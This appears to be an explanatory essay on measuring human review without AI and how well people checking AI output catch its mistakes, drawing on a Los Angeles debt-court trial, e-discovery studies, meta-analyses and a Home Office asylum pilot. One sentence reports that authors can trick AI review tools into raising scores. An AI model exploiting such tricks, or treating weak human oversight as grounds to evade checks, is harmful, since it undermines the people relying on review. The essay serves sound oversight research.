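# Falling back to human judgement when AI assists high-stakes document review

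## Measuring how well people review without the AI

Courts, government agencies and law firms are starting to use AI to search, summarise and assess documents, usually with a person making the final decision. If the AI fails or the institution withdraws it, that person has to work without it. A fallback is the planned change from assisted review, in which the person sees the AI's output before deciding, to unaided review, in which they decide from the source documents without seeing any of it. The change can cover one case, a class of cases or an office's whole workload.

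When a court withdraws a faulty AI tool, its review of filings can be no better than what its staff achieve unaided. Suppose the court's clerks catch half of the defective filings when they read alone. After the withdrawal they will again catch half, however well the court planned it. A court that never measured that share cannot tell whether the switch made its decisions safer or worse. It cannot easily find out later, because once every file comes with an AI summary, hardly anyone still decides from the documents alone. The court therefore has to measure unaided review before the AI arrives and repeat the measurement while the AI is in use, since caseloads grow, rules change and people lose skills they no longer practise.

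### The Los Angeles audit

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, measured such a baseline at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County before building an AI tool for it. They audited 188 debt collection cases in which the court had granted default judgment (judgment for the plaintiff because the defendant did not respond). Defendants respond in only 6% of the court's debt collection cases, so in most files no opposing lawyer points out what is missing, and the court's own staff are the main check. Staff receive as many as 30,000 default judgment requests each year. The researchers estimate from weekly requests and attorney-hours that a research attorney has about four minutes per case to verify over a dozen statutory requirements. The audited files averaged about 55 pages.

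In 4% of the audited cases, the team found a defect that should have barred judgment: the claim was too old, no valid sworn declaration supported it, or nothing proved that the plaintiff owned the debt. In 10%, the plaintiff had asked for more than the original complaint allowed, and the court should have reduced the award. In 32%, the papers contained errors that the plaintiff should have had to amend first. These are lower bounds, because the team did not count any requirement that an annotator had marked "unclear". The sample was also small, so the estimates are imprecise. The 4% represents seven or eight of 188 cases, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 8%. If 4% held across 30,000 requests a year, about 1,200 people would lose cases each year that the court should have thrown out.

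Those percentages describe the judgments the court issued, but a fallback plan needs the recall of the review, which is the share of defective cases it catches. Recall can't be measured from granted cases alone, because they exclude any defective requests that staff correctly refused. However, Worledge and colleagues drew about half of their sample at the request stage (the paper gives 92 cases in one place and 96 in another). In that half, they found six cases with defects that should have barred judgment, and the court had rejected none of the requests on the requirements the team audited. The measured recall was therefore zero out of six. With so few cases, the true figure could be as high as 46%, but it is very unlikely to be good.

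Measuring accuracy would have hidden this. A reviewer who approves all 92 requests when six should be rejected is still right 93% of the time. Wherever defects are rare, a reviewer can score well on accuracy by approving everything, without catching a single defect.

### Where the right answers come from

Counting the defects a reviewer missed requires first establishing which defects were there. The Los Angeles team used new annotations for this rather than the court's past decisions, because the same time pressure it wanted to study had shaped those decisions. Lawyers and court staff wrote detailed guidelines, and a lawyer on the team trained law students to apply them. Three students independently annotated each case, spending 14.1 minutes on a case on average, more than three times as long as court staff have. For each requirement, the reference answer was the one that at least two of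 the three students gave.

How far to trust those answers depends partly on how often the students agreed before the vote. Raw agreement is a poor guide when nearly every file is in order, because two people who tick "satisfied" without reading will agree almost always. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the share of cases on which two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance given how often each one gives each answer, then

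kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Zero means agreement no better than chance and one means perfect agreement. The last column below is calculated from the other two with that formula, so rounding makes it approximate.

| Requirement | Raw agreement | Kappa | Implied chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debtor's address | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Chain of title | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Request consistent with complaint | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
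| Last payment date and time limit | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Agreement to the debt | 1.00 | none | 1.00 |
| Sworn declaration | 1.00 | none | 1.00 |

Annotators agreed 92% of the time on the written-off balance, but chance alone would give 84%, so they achieved only half of the possible improvement over chance. For the bottom two requirements, every annotator marked every case as satisfied, which leaves kappa undefined because its formula divides zero by zero. This perfect agreement shows only that no annotator thought they saw a defect, and it is unknown whether they would agree about a real one.

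Kappa can also mislead by making high agreement look low. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists judged whether individual comments in peer reviews were correct. They agreed on 84.7% of the comments by human reviewers, yet kappa was 0.12, because one answer was so common that, by kappa's estimate, chance accounted for most of the agreement. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance differently, was 0.81 on the same judgements. A baseline report should therefore give the raw counts along with whichever coefficient it uses.

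The majority vote makes up for some of the disagreement. If each annotator errs on about 4% of files, as 92% agreement between pairs roughly implies, and their errors are independent, two of the three will be wrong on the same file about once in 200 files. That independence is doubtful because one lawyer trained all the students on one set of guidelines, so a mistake in the guidelines would probably turn up in all three annotations. The majority label would then be wrong too, even though kappa would be high.

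### How often legal reviewers agree

The Los Angeles requirements mostly concern facts, such as whether a date or an address appears in a sworn exhibit. Much legal review requires more judgement, and reviewers agree less about it. The longest record of how much they agree comes from e-discovery, in which the parties to a lawsuit search their own files for "responsive" documents that they must hand over.

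Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed a review of 45,004 documents from the American opioid litigation. A team of junior contract lawyers had coded them all, and a senior expert had independently coded a random 1,000, of which he or she judged 73 responsive. The junior lawyers had rejected 34% of the documents the expert accepted. The expert rejected 61% of the ones they accepted. Cormack and Grossman express this as overlap, the number of documents both sides call responsive divided by the number that at least one side does, and here it was 0.322. Working back from their percentages, that is about 48 documents out of 149. The same two sides agreed on roughly 90% of the whole sample, because most documents were plainly irrelevant, and their kappa would be about 0.44. (Cormack and Grossman favour their own rival software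 method in this dispute, but the agreement figures do not depend on it.)

Agreement between reviewers was no better in older studies. Among the studies that Cormack and Grossman collect, Webber, Chandar and Carterette (2012) report overlaps of 0.295 and 0.350 between retired analysts. Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot (2010) report overlaps of 0.163 and 0.158 between an original review for the US Department of Justice and two teams that later repeated it. One state archivist who judged the same documents twice overlapped with his own earlier answers by 0.602 to 0.806, depending on the question.

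The archivist's figures limit how much any recall number can show. If he accepted equally many documents each time, scoring his second reading against his first would give him a recall of only 75% to 89%. So the 64% recall that Cormack and Grossman give for the lawyers' machine-assisted review, measured against the expert, does not necessarily mean that the review missed a third of the evidence, because part of the shortfall is disagreement about which documents count.

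Reviewers can settle some of that difference by discussing it. In *Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records* (2020), two attorneys marked 447 paragraphs of US government records as exempt or not under the rule that protects internal deliberation. They disagreed on 75 paragraphs, for a kappa of 0.67, and in 69 of those reviewer B had marked as exempt a paragraph that reviewer A had passed. Their discussion showed that many of the disputes concerned "talking points" prepared for an official's public appearance, whose legal status was unclear. They then reached complete consensus, with A changing 60 answers and B changing 15. Much of the disagreement came from a gap in the rules rather than from carelessness, and a baseline study without the discussion would have counted it as reviewer error.

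This kind of disagreement is common. *NormasTCU* (2026) reports that annotators differed by one step on a three-step relevance scale in 28% of 812 query-document pairs from a Brazilian legal collection. Agreement is higher when researchers plant the errors. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), three legal analysts judged whether a cited document supported the point for which a brief cited it. In one set of seven moderately corrupted citations, all three agreed on six. The sample is tiny, but the pattern makes sense because a planted error has a known answer, and that answer is usually clearer than for errors in real files. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025) notes that studies applying language technology to law often use a single annotator or report no agreement figure, so they provide no evidence on how often reviewers agree.

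### Planted flaws, and a comparison that is unfair to the humans

A recent claim about unaided readers rests on planted errors. In October 2026, a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California posted a preprint on medRxiv, a server for medical papers that have not yet passed peer review. According to the Polish technology site GeekWeek, the best of 15 AI models, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96% of the methodological flaws that researchers had planted in reports of clinical trials, while human referees had found 27%.

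The human figure comes from an experiment eighteen years older, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), which randomised 607 referees of the medical journal BMJ to test whether training improved their error detection. According to the later commentary *Keep calm and carry on*, the team inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers, and the referees found on average between 2.58 and 3.0 of the major ones. That is 29% to 33%, so the 27% presumably also includes the minor errors.

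Nobody had asked those referees to list every error. A referee advises an editor, and one fatal flaw is enough to recommend rejection. A scientist who took part in what seems to have been another such BMJ test said in a letter to Times Higher Education that he had named three fatal flaws, told the journal there were more, and offered to continue if asked. A score based on the number of errors found would treat the rest as missed. GeekWeek quotes the computer scientist Nihar Shah as also saying that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because a language model keeps looking after it finds a flaw. The models also benefited from reporting guidelines that were not yet in general use in 2008.

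Early stopping cannot explain all the missed errors, though. In the 2008 experiment, the referees who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did, and fewer than 40% of them noticed that the randomisation was biased. These referees had not found a flaw they considered fatal, so they had no such flaw to stop at.

The preprint includes a second test to guard against the possibility that models had memorised the old papers. It used 58 trials published in 2026, with the same kinds of flaw planted in them, and the models were kept offline. The best model found 99% of the flaws, but no human referees read these trials, so this stronger test can't compare models with people. Гоменюк (2026) reports in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*, an article for the Russian science site N+1, that two AI models, Fable 5 and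 Opus 5, scored the reviews blind against a fixed answer key. Anthropic made both of these models and also the winning one.

Models also raised objections to 14% to 29% of the unaltered papers. Some of those objections may have been sound, since published trials contain mistakes. If they were all false alarms, a tool with the same rates would flag mostly good files where defects are as rare as in Los Angeles. Out of 1,000 files, it would flag 38 of the 40 bad ones and at least 134 good ones.

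The lesson for document review is mostly a warning about instructions. An institution that wants to know how many defects its people can find has to ask them to find every defect and give the AI the same task on the same files.

### Taking the measurement

The first step is to draw a random sample of cases at intake, before anyone has decided them, for the reason shown by the Los Angeles audit. Ordinary staff then decide these cases at their ordinary pace, with the AI output hidden. Hiding it takes some care because search rankings, highlights and the order of the queue can also reveal it. In their later trial with law students, Worledge and colleagues had to remove two small sidebar fields, the original creditor and the account number, from the unaided version because the AI had filled them in.

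Two more readers produce the reference answers by applying written guidelines to the same files, working separately and with enough time. They also must not see the AI output, because their answers would then repeat some of its mistakes and make the AI look better than it is. Where the readers differ, they discuss the case, as the two government-records attorneys did, or an arbiter decides. The institution records these disagreements because they show where its guidelines need work. Only after the disagreements are resolved does the institution compare the staff decisions with the reference answers. It computes recall and precision (the share of rejected cases that really were defective) separately for each serious kind of defect.

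Recall needs a confidence interval, whose width depends on the number of defective cases in the sample and hardly at all on the total number of files. In the opioid documents, a random sample of 1,000 contained 73 responsive ones, and Cormack and Grossman reported a 95% interval of 52.3% to 75.3% around 64.4% recall. At the Los Angeles rate of 4%, finding 50 defective cases takes 50 ÷ 0.04 = 1,250 random cases on average, and about 1,550 to be 95% sure of getting that many. The table shows how precise the recall estimate is at different sample sizes if reviewers catch 80% of the defects.

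| Defective cases in the sample | Random cases needed at 4% | 95% interval around 80% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 250 | 44% to 97% |
| 50 | 1,250 | 66% to 90% |
| 100 | 2,500 | 71% to 87% |
| 200 | 5,000 | 74% to 85% |

This takes nearly 590 hours of reading if two reference readers each spend 14.1 minutes on each of 1,250 cases, and resolving their disagreements takes more time.

An enriched sample, which deliberately includes more of the cases likely to be defective, reduces the number of files to review. Suppose the AI flags 3,000 of 30,000 requests, and these contain 900 of the 1,200 defective cases, while the other 27,000 contain the remaining 300. A sample of 150 flagged and 450 unflagged cases should include about 45 and 5 defective ones, respectively. That gives 50 defective cases from 600 files, whereas a plain random sample would need 1,250 files. But each flagged case in the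 sample now represents 20 in the full caseload and each unflagged case represents 60, so the recall calculation has to weight them accordingly. If unaided staff catch 40 of the 45 and 2 of the 5, the unweighted recall is 42 out of 50, or 84%, but the weighted recall is 920 out of 1,200, or 77%.

However, the weighted estimate depends heavily on the five defects from the unflagged pile, so its interval is wider than 50 defects would suggest. Leaving that pile out would restrict the test to defects the AI already finds. (The sample from that pile, which e-discovery lawyers call an elusion sample, can also be used to check the AI.) People may also read more suspiciously when a batch is full of bad files, so it seems wise to mix only a few of the enriched cases at a time into the normal queue. Planting defects removes the need to search for real ones, but it tests reviewers only on the kinds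 of mistakes that somebody thought to plant.

### Whether fallback protects anyone when the AI reads better

An institution that takes these measurements may find that the AI reviews documents better than its unaided staff do. In Los Angeles, the AI tool alone was more accurate than unaided law students on all seven requirements, with the widest gap, 0.87 against 0.78, on the date of last payment. According to GeekWeek, Rust thinks that leaving the review of medical research to people alone is becoming dangerous and unethical. King and Worthington (2026) go further in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, claiming that AI reviews of scholarly papers now beat those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. If the AI is the better reviewer, falling back to people makes the review worse, and in a debt court this harms the defendants.

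The evidence that people generally review worse than AI is weaker than these statements suggest. King and Worthington measured which review judges preferred, not how many errors each review caught. Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* reports that three former journal editors chose the AI's review 87% of the time, on ten pairs of reviews. King and Worthington also cite two other recent comparisons with conflicting results. In one, on 119 articles at BMJ Open, the human referees made more detailed and varied points.

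A better objection is that average accuracy is the wrong comparison. People fall back when the AI has failed or is suspected of failing, so unaided review should be compared with the AI's accuracy in that condition, on the affected cases. Suppose an AI normally catches 90% of each kind of defect and unaided staff catch 60%. A fault then makes the AI miss every defect of one kind, which accounts for a quarter of the total. Its recall drops to 67.5%, still above the staff's 60%, so withdrawing it entirely would let more defects through. Handing only that kind of defect to people and leaving the rest to the AI raises recall to 82.5%. Whether fallback helps here depends on how narrowly the institution can limit it, and working that out requires knowing unaided recall for each kind of defect.

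Independent human reading also guards against failures that test-set accuracy does not reveal. King and Worthington warn that AI reviews may push science towards uniform conclusions. Science News' *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* reports that authors can trick such tools into raising a paper's score. A bulk filer of debt claims would have a strong incentive to learn the same tricks, and if a court had only one AI reader, a trick that fooled it would work on every file.

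Measured performance also depends on how the unaided review is done. The Los Angeles students, with a checklist and up to ten minutes a case, rejected about 8 of 11 cases with barring defects, while the court had rejected none of six. The cases differ and both numbers are small (the interval for the students' rejection rate runs from 39% to 94%), but the gap is hard to attribute to chance alone. The extra time and the checklist are the obvious possible explanations. Returning to four minutes a case would protect very few defendants. If the court has to withdraw an AI tool, it would probably do better to decide fewer cases at a slower pace and let the others wait.

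## Whether people checking AI output catch its mistakes

Most institutions that use AI on documents have a person check each recommendation, and they review documents without AI only when that check isn't enough. How often they need to do so depends on how many of the AI's mistakes the checker catches and on how often the checker changes a correct answer to a wrong one, which is easier to overlook.

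### What a checker adds to the AI

Let e be the AI's error rate, a the share of its correct recommendations that the checker accepts, and c the catch rate, the share of its errors that the checker corrects. For yes-or-no decisions,

assisted accuracy = (1 − e)a + ec

Suppose the AI reads 1,000 files with an error rate of 10%, and the checker accepts 97% of its correct recommendations and catches half of its errors. The AI gets 900 files right, of which the checker accepts 873 and spoils 27. It gets 100 wrong, of which the checker corrects 50. Together they decide 923 files correctly, or 92.3%, against 90% for the AI alone. The checker helps only by correcting more errors than they introduce, which requires

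c > (1 − e)(1 − a) / e

With these numbers the threshold is 0.9 × 0.03 ÷ 0.1, or 27%. The next table keeps the same checker and varies the AI.

| AI error rate | AI alone | AI plus checker (a = 0.97, c = 0.50) | Catch rate needed to match the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 87.6% | 12% |
| 10% | 90% | 92.3% | 27% |
| 5% | 95% | 94.7% | 57% |
| 2% | 98% | 96.1% | impossible |

The same checker who improves accuracy when the AI is mediocre lowers it when the AI is very good. In the bottom row, the AI makes 20 errors in 1,000 files and the checker introduces about 29 new ones, so the two together would make more errors than the AI alone even if the checker caught all 20.

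The formula gives all errors equal weight, so it can't settle whether to keep the checker. If a court wrongly refuses a debt buyer's valid request, the buyer can usually file again, but a defendant who wrongly loses may have their wages garnished. A checker who lowers overall accuracy could still be worth keeping if they catch the serious errors.

### The Los Angeles trial

The most relevant evidence on legal documents is a trial that Worledge and colleagues ran after auditing the Los Angeles debt judgments. They recruited 66 law students for a four-hour session, including 80 minutes of training they had designed with one of the court's research attorneys. Each student then reviewed 12 debt cases against seven legal requirements, with up to ten minutes for each case. The website marked anything unfinished as satisfied. Some students had only the files and the checklist. Others also saw the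 AI's verdict on each item, a short explanation, and quotations linked to the highlighted page of the filing.

The results compare 204 case reviews done with the AI and 204 done without it. Sixty-six students reviewing 12 cases each would have produced 792 reviews, and it is unclear what happened to the rest. Students' accuracy on the requirements was 5.3 percentage points higher with the AI, a relative gain of 6.0%. They also took 25.9% less time, saving 12.8 seconds per requirement, which implies that a case took about 5.8 minutes without the AI and 4.3 minutes with it.

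| Requirement | Unaided students | AI alone | Students with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Debtor's address | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Chain of title | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Request consistent with complaint | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Agreement to the debt | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Sworn declaration | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

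Students with the AI did slightly better than the AI alone on six of the seven requirements, but these differences are not statistically significant. Averaged over all seven, the AI was wrong about 7.3% of the time and the students using it about 6.3%. Worledge and colleagues report that these students caught most of the AI's mistakes. If c was above 0.5, the formula implies that they accepted at most about 97% of its correct recommendations, so the checker in the worked example is fairly realistic.

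Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. The paper's precision and recall figures imply that, when checking the date of last payment, unaided students wrongly rejected about 42 of 172 valid filings and missed 3 of 32 defects. Students with the AI wrongly rejected about 23 and missed one. They also caught nine of 11 defects that should have barred judgment altogether, one more than the unaided students did.

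Recall rose sharply on only one requirement, that the plaintiff ask for no more than the complaint allowed. Students with the AI caught 17 of 18 excessive requests, while unaided students caught 11. Accuracy on that requirement hardly changed, because students with the AI also wrongly rejected about five more valid requests than unaided students did.

The court's own staff could do better or worse than these students. They have handled hundreds of cases and received feedback from judges, which should help them notice a wrong recommendation. But they have only about four minutes a case, so they would have less time to open the citations. They would also use the tool for months, and the trial can't show how carefully people check after hundreds of correct recommendations. Every case included a sworn declaration and proof that the defendant had agreed to the debt, so the trial couldn't test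 whether students would notice if either was missing. Only six cases had a broken chain of title, and both groups caught three of them.

The AI was also an older one, built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, and its checkers would then need to catch a larger share of them. The team is planning a year-long study with the court.

### Errors that people make because of the AI

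The catch rate can be low even when the AI hasn't misled anyone, because some files are hard enough that people would get them wrong without it. Over-reliance means following a wrong recommendation on a case that the person would otherwise have decided correctly. Nobody can see the same case for the first time both with and without the AI, so Worledge and colleagues used the unaided students as a stand-in. For each requirement, they took the cases the AI got wrong and compared how many the AI-assisted students corrected with how many the unaided students got right.

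Suppose the AI is wrong on 20 files. Unaided reviewers decide 15 correctly, and reviewers who see the AI's answer decide 12 correctly. The catch rate is 12 out of 20, or 60%, and the aided reviewers miss eight errors. The AI's advice accounts for only three of those eight, since unaided reviewers would have got five files wrong anyway.

Counting the files that the unaided reviewer got right and the assisted reviewer got wrong would overstate over-reliance, because two people reading separately often differ by chance. If their errors in the example were independent, there would be about six such files and about three that only the assisted reviewer got right. Only the difference of three files suggests harm from the advice.

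By this comparison, the students over-relied on the AI in a few cases for each requirement. Their overall accuracy still rose because they gained more than they lost, by accepting correct recommendations that unaided students would have missed.

An institution considering a fallback needs both numbers. The catch rate shows how many AI errors reach the final decision despite human checking. The over-reliance figure shows how many of those errors the institution would avoid by hiding the AI's answer. In the example, hiding the answer on the 20 faulty files prevents three wrong decisions, but hiding it on every file also removes the AI's help on the files it gets right.

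### A wrong mark that teachers could check by counting

The Los Angeles students had to search long files for evidence. Greek schoolteachers in an experiment did not have that difficulty, but they still left much of the error uncorrected.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 teachers to mark a piece of student work that already carried a mark of 5 out of 10. A list labelled each of the student's five answers as correct or incorrect, so teachers could work out the fair mark by counting. For about half of the teachers, the 5 was too harsh, because the work had four correct answers and deserved an 8. For the others, the 5 was too lenient, because the work had one correct answer and deserved a 2. The researchers randomly told some teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and others that an AI system had.

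| Existing mark | Average distance from fair mark, "colleague" label | Average distance from fair mark, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| 5, when the work deserved 8 | 1.39 points | 1.59 points |
| 5, when the work deserved 2 | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

When the existing mark was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought an AI had given it. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, the estimated difference was 0.30 points (95% interval 0.10 to 0.50), which is 22% of the average distance under the "colleague" label.

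When the mark was too lenient, the difference between the two labels was not significant. The data can't establish the paper's claim that teachers corrected lenient marks equally well under both labels. The 95% interval runs from 0.63 points closer to the fair mark under the AI label to 0.41 points further away, so it includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks.

The existing mark seems to have mattered more than its label. A teacher who left the 5 alone would have been three points from the fair mark, and even the most accurate group, who had the answer practically worked out for them, ended 1.39 points away on average. Some of that distance may reflect disagreement about marking, since a teacher might think a 2 too discouraging for any student. But much of it looks like a general reluctance to move far from a number someone else has already written down. If so, a court that withdraws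 an AI tool and has junior staff write the recommendations instead will keep most of the problem. To avoid it, the final reviewer has to form a view from the documents before seeing anyone's recommendation.

It is less clear why the AI label made a difference. Goulas and colleagues attribute about 73% of the effect on harsh marks to a belief that the AI was the more able grader, yet they also report that teachers rated the human grader as more able in both situations. Teachers gave these ratings after marking, so they may partly have been justifying their marks. The effect appeared among teachers who were under 51, held postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, but the differences between subgroups are uncertain. These results give no reason to expect that staff who are comfortable with technology will check its output more strictly.

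### Research that strengthened wrong beliefs

Each teacher made one quick judgement, rewarded with a €0.50 donation to charity. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies that gave people more time and better pay. The studies used difficult two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right.

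In Study 1, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions alone, discussed them with GPT-3.5, and then gave final answers. The researchers had picked the questions so that the AI's direct answers were right on three of each person's four questions. People scored 55% alone and 71% after the discussion. They would have scored 75% by always copying the AI's direct answer.

We can fill in the formula with the paper's counts. Each person faced one question on which the AI's direct answer was wrong, and 72 of the 192 people got that question right, a catch rate of 37.5%. In 20 of those 72 conversations, the AI had switched to the right answer by itself. People's overall score of 71% then implies that they ended up agreeing with only about 82% of the AI's correct answers. Rejecting correct answers therefore lowered their score more than catching errors raised it, and at that acceptance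 rate they would have needed to catch 54% of the AI's errors to match its accuracy.

Half the participants first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. They were more accurate than the others when the AI was wrong, but the researchers found no significant improvement overall.

Study 2 had 106 freelancers answer 48 questions each over several weeks, for $17.50 a question. They read GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes per question researching it online. Their final accuracy was 74%, again about the same as the AI's 75%. The half who also received a list of AI-written questions to guide their research scored 73%.

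Researching the AI's answer made participants more confident in it, even when it was wrong. This happened even with later participants, who could earn a $15 bonus for almost every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people found support for one of the AI's claims and took it as support for its conclusion. The same could easily happen with a legal file. A clerk who finds the quoted payment date on the cited page has confirmed the quotation, but the legal claim may still be too old, or another exhibit may give a different date.

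A further ten people answered the same questions with web search and no AI, and they averaged 73%. Their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and the two best scored higher than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, whose scores varied much less. Seeing the AI's answers seems to have pulled the scores of both weak and strong participants towards the AI's own accuracy. The researchers didn't assign people to the group without AI at random, and ten is very few, so this is only a hint. If it holds up, an office that chose its best people for unaided review could do better than its staff's average suggests.

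### The average over hundreds of experiments

These experiments disagree on whether a person with an AI beats the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07).

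When people outperformed the AI, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One research team in the collection found both outcomes using the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate on each task. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

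Most of the AI systems in that collection were older than today's language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026) updated it in *AutoAnalysis* with 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, the combination again did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35, 95% interval −0.52 to −0.18). AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the human authors checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual figures may be wrong. Still, the two collections hardly overlap and show the same pattern.

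*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2024 trial in which doctors using GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for doctors without it and 92% for the model alone. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reviews earlier studies of face matching for identity checks, in which people with an AI also never did better than the AI alone.

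For a court that must leave the decision to a person, the most important comparison is between people using AI and people working alone, and the averages favour using the AI. They give much less support to the claim that people will reliably catch the mistakes of an AI that is more accurate than they are.

These averages may not be the limit of what people can do, because most of the studies gave participants little chance to find out when the AI was reliable. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 collection and found that only ten had conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. In the studies where the AI explained its output, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone when participants got no feedback (g = −0.31),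 and tended to do better when they got it (g = 0.30, though the interval includes zero). No study varied the feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies may explain this result.

The objection is weaker for document review than for AI assistance in general. A clerk who approves a defective debt claim will rarely hear about it, because few defendants respond. The clerk's job therefore resembles the experiments without feedback, which had the worst results.

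### What makes an AI error easier to catch

Reviewers did better when they could quickly check the AI against the source. In the Los Angeles trial, students with the AI made 62% fewer errors on the written-off balance, 48% fewer on the debtor's address and 47% fewer on the date of last payment. Each of these facts is somewhere in a long file, and a highlighted quotation shows the reader where. The improvement was not statistically significant for the chain of title, which requires reasoning across several documents. Worledge and colleagues chose citations because earlier research had found that free-form explanations can increase reliance on wrong answers, while verifiable evidence can reduce it.

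Citations mostly help reviewers catch errors of commission, such as a wrong date, which they can check against the quoted line. They help much less with errors of omission, in which the AI leaves something out. The Los Angeles tool retrieved either four or ten pages for each question, from files that averaged 55 pages. When it found too little evidence, it flagged the requirement, so a failed search usually took some of the reviewer's time rather than letting a defect through. But if it found a sworn statement supporting the claim and didn't retrieve an exhibit contradicting it, the reviewer would see "Satisfied" beside an accurate quotation and would find the exhibit only by reading further.

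Expertise helps when the reviewer knows something that the AI doesn't. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people talking to a language model had outperformed both the model alone and people alone. On the factual questions, participants did worse when they talked to the model for longer. This suggests that many had answered the questions they already knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. That strategy works only when people know things the model gets wrong, and newer models make fewer such mistakes. A court attorney may still know that a particular debt buyer's records are unreliable, but general legal training is probably less useful for catching the AI's mistakes than it was.

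Extra time had mixed effects. Twenty minutes of research per question didn't help the freelancers beat the AI, perhaps because they spent much of it trying to support an answer they had already seen. The Los Angeles students were faster and more accurate with the AI. Reading the source before seeing the AI's answer may help more than spending the same time checking afterwards, but none of these experiments tested that order directly.

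The direction of an AI error determines who is harmed and may affect how readily people notice it. In a debt case, a wrong "Satisfied" harms the defendant, while a wrong flag delays the plaintiff. If the Greek result carries over to legal decisions, officials would let a wrong recommendation to refuse an application stand more often when it came from an AI than when it came from a colleague. The Los Angeles trial shows no general sign of this, since on most requirements students with the AI rejected fewer valid filings than unaided students did. School marks also differ greatly from asylum or debt decisions, so an institution would have to measure separately how often its reviewers catch wrong recommendations to grant and to refuse.

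### The Home Office asylum pilot

An agency can run a careful-looking pilot without measuring whether people catch the AI's mistakes. Between May and October 2024, the Home Office, the UK interior ministry, tested a tool that summarised asylum interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages, for the officials who decide the claims. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compared 334 cases handled with the summaries to 95 handled without them.

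Officials with the summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster, a 32% reduction that works out to about 49 minutes per case instead of 72. Quality assessors then examined a sample of decisions from both groups and approved a similar proportion from each. The Home Office concluded that the tool had neither improved nor harmed the quality of decisions.

However, technical specialists had checked every summary before the officials saw it. They removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and officials handled those cases in the usual way. This was a sensible way to protect applicants, but it means the pilot can't show whether officials would have noticed the faulty summaries. Its result applies to a tool with a specialist checking every summary, and the 23 minutes doesn't include the specialists' time. If a full rollout dropped that check and the fault rate stayed at 9%, 1,000 cases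 would produce 90 faulty summaries, and officials who caught half of them would still be working from the other 45.

There are reasons to doubt that officials would catch even half of the mistakes. The summaries had no references to the transcript, so officials had to search it to check a statement. Omissions are even harder to catch, because an official reading a summary that leaves out an episode of torture has no sign that anything is missing. In the survey after the pilot's opening phase, 23% of the 26 respondents were not fully confident in the summaries.

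The evaluation looked for over-reliance by interviewing 11 officials, none of whom felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions. This is weak evidence, since a person who overlooked something because the summary left it out would have no reason to feel influenced. The ministry could have learned more by giving the removed summaries to officials in a mock exercise on closed cases and comparing their decisions with those of colleagues who had only the transcripts.

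### Whether oversight rules legitimise flawed tools

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks this kind of gap is typical. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect. He also argued that the policies do harm. They give officials and the public a false sense of security, which makes it easier to adopt a flawed tool, and they let the agency and the vendor shift blame for the tool's errors to the person who signed the decision.

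Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review that case and decide whether to approve it.

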